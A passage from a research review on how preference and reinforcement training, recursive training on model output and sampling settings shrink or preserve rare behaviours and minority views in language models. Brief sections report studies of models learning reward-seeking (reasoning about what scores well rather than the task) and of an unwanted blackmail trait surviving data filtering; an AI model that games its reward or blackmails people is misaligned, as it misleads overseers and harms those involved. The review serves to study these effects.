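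A count can also hide changes within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ran chains on pictures of clothing and added random noise to the generated examples between generations. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its level in the real data. The noise had made genuine bags less typical and caused the classifier to label other items as bags. Counting the answers that a classifier labels as "expressing view X" could hide the same kind of change if later answers only vaguely resembled the view.

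### Restarting from pretrained weights

The OPT-125m chain in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from drift. After the first generation it had kept 75%, slightly less than the expected 78%. But every generation started again from the original pretrained weights, so a word missing from one training set could reappear in the next.

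Le tested this explanation by comparing a chain that restarted from the pretrained weights with one that continued from the previous generation's weights. Both trained on abstracts of computational linguistics papers written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Compared with a third chain trained only on fresh text, the restarting chain typically gave rare words in human text about 38% less probability, and the continuing chain about 56% less. The decline had levelled off in the restarting chain but was still getting worse in the continuing one.

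Restarting had the opposite effect in a second experiment, which tested the chains on which of 50 cities each of 2,000 invented people lived in. The model could not have learned these facts in pretraining. When no one moved and 30% of the text was fresh, the restarting chain named the right city for 19% of people and the continuing chain for 65%. A model trained only on fresh text did so for 55%. But the continuing chain also gave more outdated answers. When 40% of people moved in each generation, it named a former city for 21% of them, compared with 8% for the restarting chain.

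Pretrained weights can therefore preserve minority views and rare behaviours, but only those that pretraining included. A minority view that is well represented in web text might return each time a developer restarts from the base model, as Meta did with Llama 2. Developers would have to reteach any habit they added after pretraining, such as Beam's abstention. Continuing from the last round's weights would preserve such a habit better, but by analogy with the invented people, it might also preserve preferences that users no longer hold.

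Fine-tuning the same pretrained model afresh in every generation does not always prevent decline. When Yoon and colleagues did this with the image model Stable Diffusion, the pictures still became unrecognisable within about six generations. Even when 90% of the images in each training set were real, a standard measure of distance from the originals doubled. Keeping all earlier images in the training set did not prevent the decline either.

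The guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, mattered most of all the settings. At the common value of 7.5, colours became saturated and patterns repeated. At 1.0, the pictures blurred, and for one dataset 2.5 was best. Yoon and colleagues reproduced the trend at 7.5 by assuming that only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail were passed on to the next generation. They chose that percentage to fit the data, so the match is weak evidence for the mechanism. Still, a sampling setting that biases the pictures in one direction does so again after every restart. Training also ran for 100 passes through the data per generation, compared with two for OPT, and this probably left less of the pretrained model intact.

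### When the same random draws return

Some of the fastest losses in the literature may come from a software setting. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a researcher gives a batch of prompts one random seed, vLLM uses the same random draws for every prompt, so it tends to pick the same words at the same position in unrelated texts. A model trained on those texts learns to favour those words, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draws favour them again.

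In a chain of StableLM-2-1.6B models, reusing the random seed reduced the share of four-word sequences that were unique from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When Liu and Han changed only the seed between generations, the share stayed at 0.95. For all seven models that lost variety quickly with a reused seed, the share stayed at 0.98 or above when every prompt had its own seed. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which makes no random draws, so seed reuse cannot explain their results.

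The fault could also make drift look like selection. The favoured phrases depend on the seed, so if a researcher ran ten chains with the same seed, similar phrases would probably take over in all ten. Unless the researcher checked the seeds, the reward would appear to favour those phrases. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models in the study became incoherent within three generations while their variety scores stayed high.

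### From rare words to minority preferences

These chains give good evidence that copying text removes rare items by chance, and that a consistent filter removes them much faster. They are weaker evidence about preferences. Le's largest model has 125 million parameters, and even Liu and Han's have at most four billion. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left RLHF-style human filtering for future work.

A rare word is also a poor proxy for a rare value. Once a word has gone from a trigram model's training text, the model has almost no way to produce it. But a view can be expressed in many ways, and a language model may infer it from related views that are still in the data. Answers to a moral question could also become unanimous without any word disappearing, because "acceptable" and "not acceptable" use the same common vocabulary.

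Several papers nevertheless extend the results to social groups. Shumailov and colleagues note that improbable events often matter to marginalised groups, and *Position* (2026), an essay on low-resource communities, argues that dominant viewpoints will become even more over-represented with each generation. Both are arguments about what would follow from collapse and are not based on experiments that tracked a group's views along a chain of models.

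*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) comes closer, because it tracked how language models associate professions with gender. Over repeated training on synthetic text, "nurse" became more strongly associated with women and "professor" with men, before ordinary measures of language modelling had worsened much. Drift would have weakened some of these associations and strengthened others, so the fact that existing stereotypes generally grew stronger suggests a bias in the models or in how they were sampled. Generating more text would probably not remove that bias. But stereotypes are associations in text, and their growth does not show what happens to an opinion that some users want the model to express.

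Preference training also updates the model differently. In the filtered chains, rejected text was left out of the next training set. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer relative to the preferred one, so it can act against a minority view more directly than any of these filters. However, the KL penalty limits how far the model moves. Experiments on chains that only copy and filter text cannot show which effect is stronger.

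## Experiments that follow behaviours through preference and reinforcement training

Unlike the copying chains, several experiments from 2026 train a model with a reward and measure a behaviour repeatedly during training. Most follow a single training run rather than a chain of rounds, so they are better evidence about selection than about drift.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive the same equation for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*.

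Let s(y) measure how strongly response y shows some trait, and let ω(y) be the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of y. After the update, the average of s equals the old model's average of ω · s. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after, so ω itself averages 1. The change in the trait's average level T is therefore

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

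A second term, E[ω Δs], appears if the scores change. This can happen with traits measured inside the network, because the same response may produce different internal activity after an update. For traits visible in the text, such as flattery, this term is zero because the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

If a response either shows a behaviour or doesn't, the covariance takes a simpler form:

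$$\Delta p = p\,(\bar{\omega} - 1)$$

Here p is the behaviour's share and ω̄ is the average factor among the responses that show it. The behaviour spreads if those responses gain probability on average, even when the reward does not depend on the behaviour. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

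### Traits outside the reward

The paper's first test uses a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each action has a hidden quality, which alone determines how often it earns a reward. Some actions also have an arbitrary trait, and the researchers chose how strongly that trait correlated with quality. They trained the table with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. The reward was the same in every setting, but the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively.

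In the second test, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Except in runs without hints, each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After 100 updates, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints barely affected models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

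With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward. At 50%, following the hint beats guessing but earns only half the reward of solving the problem. Following the hint still became nearly universal, probably because copying it was easier for such a small model than doing the arithmetic.

The Price equation matched the change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the equation is true by definition and the estimate uses the updated model's own probabilities, so any mismatch could only come from sampling error. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast new ones. The informative result is that the hints' accuracy determined whether the habit spread.

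A third test followed 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on maths problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Five control features with almost no correlation to correctness stayed near their starting levels overall. However, the researchers tracked only features active in at least 10% of samples, which left out the rare ones.

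### How a harmless behaviour can disappear

Hitchhiking can also remove a behaviour that no rater dislikes. Suppose 2% of a model's answers about end-of-life care mention a minority religious view that raters don't object to, but 80% of those answers are long-winded, compared with 20% of the others. If each round divides the probability of each long-winded answer by four relative to concise ones, the share of answers that mention the view falls to 0.95% after one round and 0.62% after two.

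The share then levels off at about 0.5%, because a fifth of the answers that mention the view are concise and the reward doesn't penalise them. Drift could still eliminate the view at this level. The chance that 300 answers include no mention of it rises from 0.2% at the original share to 22% at the new one. If every answer that mentioned the view were long-winded, the share would keep falling, reaching 0.16% after two rounds.

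In repeated chains, this would look like selection against the view itself, since every chain would lose it. A developer could find the real cause by looking only at the concise answers. The view's share of those answers would stay at 0.5% throughout, whereas a reward that disfavoured the view would reduce that share too.

The experiments support the separate steps of this argument, but none of them followed a rare, harmless behaviour until it disappeared. The table shows that a trait can decline solely because of what it correlates with, and the internal features suggest that the same happens in a language model.

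### Forecasts from the starting share

Reflection AI tried to predict changes before they happened. Its report on Beam combines two measurements from the start of reinforcement learning: a behaviour's share p and its reward advantage g. The advantage is the average gap in reward between responses with and without the behaviour, in units of the typical spread of rewards within a group. The forecast is

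$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 2\,c\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

where c is a learning constant that the developers fitted once, on a single completed run. A behaviour with positive g spreads, one with negative g declines, and one with g near zero stays close to its starting share. This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population, and it has the same share-weighted updates as the policy gradient discussed earlier, so rare behaviours change slowly.

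Reflection AI tested a related forecast on 318 training runs, predicting how much each component of the reward, such as the score for a particular principle, would rise during training. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. A simpler predictor, the best reward that the starting model reached within k attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the forecast accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the simpler predictor for about 21%.

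Those correlations are for reward, not for the shares of particular behaviours. For behaviours, the report claims only that the equation predicted whether a given fault would spread or decline under different reward functions. The developers used these predictions to change the reward and suppress faults such as heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. This is practical evidence that g determines the direction of change.

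The method is less useful for rare behaviours. The developers estimate p and g from a few dozen scored groups. With 40 groups of eight responses, for example, a behaviour with a 0.5% share would appear once or twice on average and not at all about 20% of the time, leaving almost no data for estimating its reward advantage.

The advantage can also change during training. In the test of internal features, most of the movement happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A forecast based only on the initial correlation with reward would have missed this.

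Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful behaviour only if the behaviour succeeds often enough at the start. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained agents on games in which a familiar key usually opens a chest, but switching to something else sometimes works better. When training included enough successful switches, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy, rather than simply strengthening the habit of using the key.

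When successful switches were rare, training did strengthen that habit, and the agents ended up worse than without reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the success rate of switching after a failure as a general skill, measured across all the problems and not just on one chest. If so, examples from related situations can help protect a rare behaviour, and the sample size n in the drift formulas should include some of them.

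How widely a behaviour is useful may also matter. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about what will score well instead of about the task. This habit can come to dominate even from a very rare start if training covers enough different environments, because success in one environment also reinforces it in the others. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs. By the same logic, a habit that is useful in only one kind of conversation would not be reinforced by success in others.

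The toy model rests on untested assumptions, for example that getting better at a task directly does not also improve reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

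However, the same trait can change differently in different models. In an earlier study with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training continues. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A forecast fitted to one developer's training runs may therefore not hold for another's.

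### Eleven mixtures of opinion

None of these experiments involves raters with conflicting values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts with survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ. They compared groups by political party, education and religion. They had a language model write 25 variants of each training question, then built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

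Three models with seven or eight billion parameters went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. On questions the training covered, all five paths made the larger group's answers more dominant in the model than in the training set. This effect was smallest in the two paths that ended with GRPO. On questions the training did not cover, the models also moved towards the larger group, but less strongly, and they changed little once its share passed 70%.

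The researchers found the same pattern whether they scored only each model's most probable answer or its full probabilities. The first method could explain some of the exaggeration in its results, because a model that gave the majority answer a probability of 70% on every question would be scored as matching the majority every time.

The SFT result is surprising because SFT should copy its training mixture. These models favoured answers that were already common, even though no reward encouraged this, much as the networks in the copying experiments sharpened their distributions. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the mixture much more closely.

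Next, Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could undo a preference. They started with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT largely replaced the old preference with that of the new training data. Whatever its starting point, the model agreed equally with both parties when the new training set was between 40% and 60% Democratic.

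DPO kept more of the starting preference. A balanced training set left each model close to where it had started, and a strongly partisan model became neutral only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other side. This fits the formula for the DPO optimum, in which evenly split votes leave the reference model's odds unchanged. To bring odds of 99 to 1 to even, the votes would have to favour the other side by 99^β to 1. With β at 0.1, that means about 61% of the votes.

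For some models that went through GRPO, no mixture restored equal agreement. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it learns nothing when all the answers are the same. If a model gives the minority's answer 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will not contain it. The order of training stages therefore matters, because a stage that makes a model very confident can leave a later GRPO stage with few differences in reward to learn from, even if the later reward is fair to both sides.

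A later stage can also hide an earlier preference without erasing it. Some of the models learned Republican answers in the first stage and Democratic ones in the second. When the researchers scaled down the second stage's changes to the weights, 59% of the Democratic answers became Republican. In models that had learned Democratic answers in both stages, only 1% did.

The experiment measures one or more stages of training on a fixed set of survey answers, so it does not show what happens when each round learns from the previous model's text. It also represents each group by its most common answer, which leaves out minorities within each group.

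### Preferences passed on by teachers and judges

Training data that contains no opinions can still change a model's values. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of maths word problems. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models moved towards their teacher's side on the survey questions, even when teacher and student came from different model families.

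Judges can also pass on traits to the models they score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a disposition such as harshness or rudeness scored a student model's outputs, such as numbers or syllables. After 80 training steps, six of twelve tests showed a statistically clear change in the student. In two of those six, the student had moved away from the judge's disposition, and in one of those two it had first moved towards it. A developer who measured the student only once could therefore get the direction wrong.

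Filtering the data does not reliably remove the traits a teacher passes on. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning, and found that filtering out examples of the traits worked surprisingly poorly. For two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts did not.

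These results show that a behaviour can survive the removal of every visible example if the teacher's other text still transmits it, so infrequent behaviours are not always easily lost. A minority preference can survive this way only if the teacher shares it. If the teacher favours the majority, its answers to maths problems may push the student towards the majority as well, and a developer who checked only the opinion data would not see why.

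### Variety from one round to the next

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made a model's answers less varied than SFT alone did. They compared training methods, not successive rounds of training. Studies that repeat the rounds have mostly measured quality or the variety of solutions to maths problems.

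*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used a model to judge its own answers and trained it for three rounds. Human raters preferred the later versions to the SFT baseline by a growing margin, and scores on standard language tests stayed roughly the same, but neither measure would detect the loss of a rare answer.

Quality can also stop improving after a few rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran three rounds on two starting models, using the rewards implied by an earlier round of DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark fell in the third round, as it did for a comparison method that used a language model as the judge. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may be the cause, but does not test this.

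*Progress or Regress?* (2024) measured variety directly by sampling 50 answers to every problem in each round and comparing their wording, meaning and logic. All three kinds of variety fell over the rounds with both repeated SFT and repeated DPO, although DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning.

Variety fell among correct answers as well as incorrect ones. If training rewards only correctness, the KL-regularised optimum should preserve the proportions among correct answers. Chance, larger updates to common solutions, or a tendency of the model to sharpen its distribution could each explain the fall, and the averages are not enough to distinguish these causes. The averages are also a poor guide to rare methods, since a method used in 2% of answers would be missing from a sample of 50 about 36% of the time.

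Variety sometimes rises at first. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used expert iteration, in which a model generates solutions, a filter keeps the correct ones and the model trains on them. The variety of solutions rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy also improved most, then mostly levelled off or slipped. After four rounds, the 13-billion-parameter model seemed to word every solution differently, but the variety of the underlying calculations had stopped growing. Counting different texts would have made it look as if the model was still finding new methods.

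A similar problem arises when models write the questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) studies self-play, in which one model sets problems for another to solve. Questions can look varied within a round while repeating those of earlier rounds, or use new wording to test a skill the solver has already practised. The paper therefore compares new questions with a memory of old ones and groups them by the skill they require.

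Few of these studies isolate the effect of resetting the reference model, which in theory matters a great deal. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes an especially clear case. The reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model, and the current model is also the reference in each round. If training reached the optimum, the next model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

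When β is 1, each round squares the odds between any two answers. The same happened in the earlier typicality bias example when raters got used to the latest model's style, except that here the answer's quality has no effect. Squaring the odds can help when the most common answer is right, but a minority preference would disappear almost immediately.

None of these experiments follows a minority preference through many rounds of preference training. Liu and colleagues' survey questions would be a practical starting point for one that does. Suppose a model gives the minority's answer 30% of the time and 30% of raters prefer that answer. With β at 1 and a fixed reference model, theory predicts that the answer's share will fall to 15.5% in the first round and stay there. If the reference is reset every round, the share should be 3.3% after three rounds and 0.6% after five. In the coin-toss control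 described earlier, the average should stay at 30%, and any differences between chains would measure drift.

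## What released models show, and whether the missing answers can be recovered

Most controlled experiments use small models and simplified training. Released models are larger and have had full production training, but outsiders can't rerun it. Researchers instead compare released models with earlier checkpoints, with people and with each other. They can also test whether a model can still give an answer it rarely gives when a user asks for it.

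### From the base model to the finished one

The clearest record of declining output diversity comes from Olmo 3, because its developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these seven-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

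The Think and Instruct lines of models went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO. The Think line learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct line learned from a broader mix of sources. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
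|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full pipelines, the largest loss of variety came from imitating example answers, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think line to its two teachers, whose answers covered a narrow range. DPO then did considerable damage in the Instruct line but almost none in the Think line, probably because the Think line had little variety left to lose.

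The Instruct line also regained some variety by accident. Its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and training on broader data raised this to 62%. But the measure can't show whether the original answers returned or the new teachers' answers replaced them.

Part of the decline in variety comes from removing mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following instructions and 57% to 64% on maths, but less than 10% on one of the coding tests. RL-Zero kept more variety partly because it improved less. Its models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. On story writing, where its rewards gave no guidance, it kept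 almost all its variety and wrote stories about as good as the base model's.

The results for contested topics are the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. However, according to a model trained to recognise contradictions, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than not, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing different positions or was just inconsistent, and they say their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared. Even with better measures, a sample of sixteen answers would miss a view that appears in 1% of answers 85% of the time.

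*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) looked more directly at the effect of preference training by comparing five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. In four pairs, the model without preference training had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect of SFT. But in some pairs the two models came from different developers, so other differences in training could matter too.

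The researchers used each model to simulate a population, for example by describing a different person in each prompt. One task asked each simulated person twice for the colour they associated with each of 199 words. The researchers then compared the variation between one person's two answers with the variation between different people's answers, much as F_ST separates variation within groups from variation between them. A model could produce many colours and still score near zero if every simulated person drew from the same range. Real people scored 15.8, and no model came close to human diversity on the study's tasks. The preference-trained models were generally less diverse than their counterparts.

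### Compared with people

Measuring under-representation requires a comparison with people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) set the pattern by comparing nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with US survey respondents. Some were base models and the others had been trained on human feedback. Later papers cite it for finding that the models trained on feedback leaned left, and that telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not make its answers match that group's.

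A later comparison used everyday chatbot requests instead of survey questions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses were hand-picked to express opposite values, a third was hand-picked to balance them, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

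The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones. The other contrasts "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both, and most were near the middle. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side.

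Zhang and colleagues say the models' responses align with 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is the share of people within the models' range, not the share who would get the answer they wanted. It also depends heavily on the most traditional model scores. When scoring people, the researchers excluded the times they chose the ordinary model answer, which may have made people look further from the models than they are.

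Most people in the survey were near the middle, but the models were not, so training that simply exaggerates the majority's preference does not explain the direction of the gap. If the raters and written guidelines behind these models had reflected the survey population, the exponential tilt should have favoured balanced answers. Either the people who shaped the models differed from the general public, or the models leaned this way before preference training. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, so the language of a request affects which values appear.

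### Similar answers from different laboratories

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between different laboratories' models would recover less variety than users might hope. Switching would help if each laboratory's models lost different answers. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, selected 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They report details for 25 of the models.

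A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request tested. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies and countries, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used several identical phrases when describing iPhone cases.

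The high scores are less striking because the answers share a prompt. Answers to unrelated prompts scored only about 0.11, but they have no topic in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of answers to the same prompt score above 0.8 even when their ideas differ. They still found some real convergence, since ordinary pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

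They also disputed the paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. When they labelled the original responses, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest were a long tail of rarer comparisons. The tail matters for recovery because it shows that the model can still produce the rare ideas.

Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same prompts. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

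Mixing models adds only a little variety. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as people from five countries. They scored how far apart the five sets of answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real national majorities scored 44.1, and the best single model scored 36.1. They also tried every way of assigning a model to each country, almost 1.9 million in all, and the best combination scored only about 37.8.

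### Successive versions of one family

Comparing a developer's successive models is the closest that observation comes to counting variants over rounds. Xu and colleagues did not set out to do this, but their results include three dated models from each of six families:

| Family | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.4 (2.5-32B, September 2024) | 24.6 (3-32B, April 2025) | 29.8 (3.5-27B, February 2026) |
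| GPT | 25.5 (4o-mini, July 2024) | 31.4 (5-mini, August 2025) | 25.1 (5.4, March 2026) |
| Grok | 25.2 (3, February 2025) | 30.6 (4, July 2025) | 27.4 (4.3, April 2026) |
| Claude | 28.9 (3.5 Haiku, October 2024) | 26.6 (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | 28.4 (Opus 4.7, April 2026) |
| Gemini | 36.1 (2.5 Pro, June 2025) | 33.2 (3 Flash, December 2025) | 32.6 (3.1 Flash-Lite, March 2026) |
| Llama | 35.0 (3.1-70B, July 2024) | 33.2 (3.3-70B, December 2024) | 23.6 (4 Scout, April 2025) |

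The scores fall steadily in two families, rise steadily in one, and both rise and fall in three. If their order were random, scores would on average fall steadily in one family in six and rise steadily in one in six, so the table shows no sign of a general decline.

It could easily miss one, however. Several rows mix small and large models, and random sampling alone produced scores between 7 and 15. The scores also measure how well a model distinguishes five cultures when told to, which could improve even while its ordinary answers become less varied. Comparing versions doesn't isolate the effect of another round of preference training either, because developers may change the pretraining data, model size and training recipe all at once, or return to a base model that has had no preference training.

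Laboratories remove some behaviours on purpose, such as giving instructions for making weapons, but a variety score still counts this as a loss. Developers may also want a cautious default on a contested question. An outsider who sees only the two models cannot tell whether an answer disappeared by design, as a side effect of the reward, or through bad luck in sampling.

Drift is a poor explanation for the shared lean in Zhang and colleagues' survey. If 21 models started out evenly balanced between traditional and secular answers and then drifted independently, the chance that all of them would end up on the same side is about one in a million. This doesn't show that preference training caused the lean, because the models learned from much of the same web text and some learned from each other's output. Populations from one source can also end up alike by losing the same rare variants, as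 Fuerst and Maruyama found for animals. Only the repeated chains with a coin-toss control described earlier could separate these causes.

### Asking for several answers at once

An answer that is missing from ordinary samples may still be easy to recover by changing the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers included at least one with traditional values, averaged across models. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. When the researchers instead asked each model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. At 4% per answer, it would take about 23 ordinary answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. For survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

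This is strong evidence that the models still had these answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss of variety on their own. However, the change they tested was stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. This reduced accuracy and did not restore variety, but it is only weak evidence about whether asking for variety directly would work.

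In verbalized sampling, a related method, the user also asks the model for probabilities. A typical request, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. A program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that typicality bias in the preference data has made one joke too likely, but the model can still list others and estimate how common they are.

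Asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 78%. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they covered 92% and 89%. The test doesn't measure how much of the original variety either prompt restores, because both models had already been through preference training and no base model was included. Simple questions with a known list of answers are also an easier case than moral disagreements.

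Asking for originality is less reliable than asking for a list. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Embedding scores for variety rose sharply. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But variety, expressed as a number of equally common ideas, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that could not be sorted roughly doubled.

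Raising the sampling temperature may not recover the missing answers. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that higher ones did not consistently bring in more values. In the earlier example with a 60/40 vote and a β of 0.1, training made A 57.7 times as likely as B. If temperature acted on whole answers, a setting of 10 would raise these odds to the power of one tenth, giving 1.5 to 1 and restoring the vote exactly. In practice, temperature acts on each word separately, so a setting of 10 would produce nonsense.

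Temperature also cannot change which answer is most likely. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) therefore compared adjusting it with retraining the model. On US opinion questions, a one-billion-parameter model's answers initially differed from the public's by an average distance of 0.22. The best single temperature reduced this to 0.17, while training on the public's answer shares reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. Training on open-ended answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* worked less well. The model still matched none of the public's answers on about 20% of new questions, down from 30%, and it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

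### Asking for a particular view

Loss is most serious when a model cannot express a view even on request. The simplest test is to name a group in the prompt, but a poor result may only mean that the prompt was too vague. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) also gave models examples of a group's opinions. A base model guessed these opinions without human labels by searching for the set of answers that best predicted one another.

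With these examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the most common answer in different countries 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey data. Both results were about eight points higher than when the model was given only the country's name. When the researchers scrambled the examples so that they were equally accurate but less consistent with each other, the advantage disappeared. A consistent description of a group seems to help the model more than a list of separate facts.

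Results improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no clear gain for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method works least well for groups that are scarce in pretraining data, which are also the groups most likely to need it. The test scores only each country's most common answer, so a model could do well while ignoring every minority within a country.

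These results come from finished models, so they do not show whether training made the models harder to steer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models towards one side of a disagreement and checking them during training. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one view, from steerability loss, in which it stops following instructions to take another. Default collapse can occur without steerability loss. For example, a model could recommend meat by default and still write good vegan recipes on request.

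Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions covering six cultural dimensions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and held out about half the questions for testing, including every question about work and family. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4, reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

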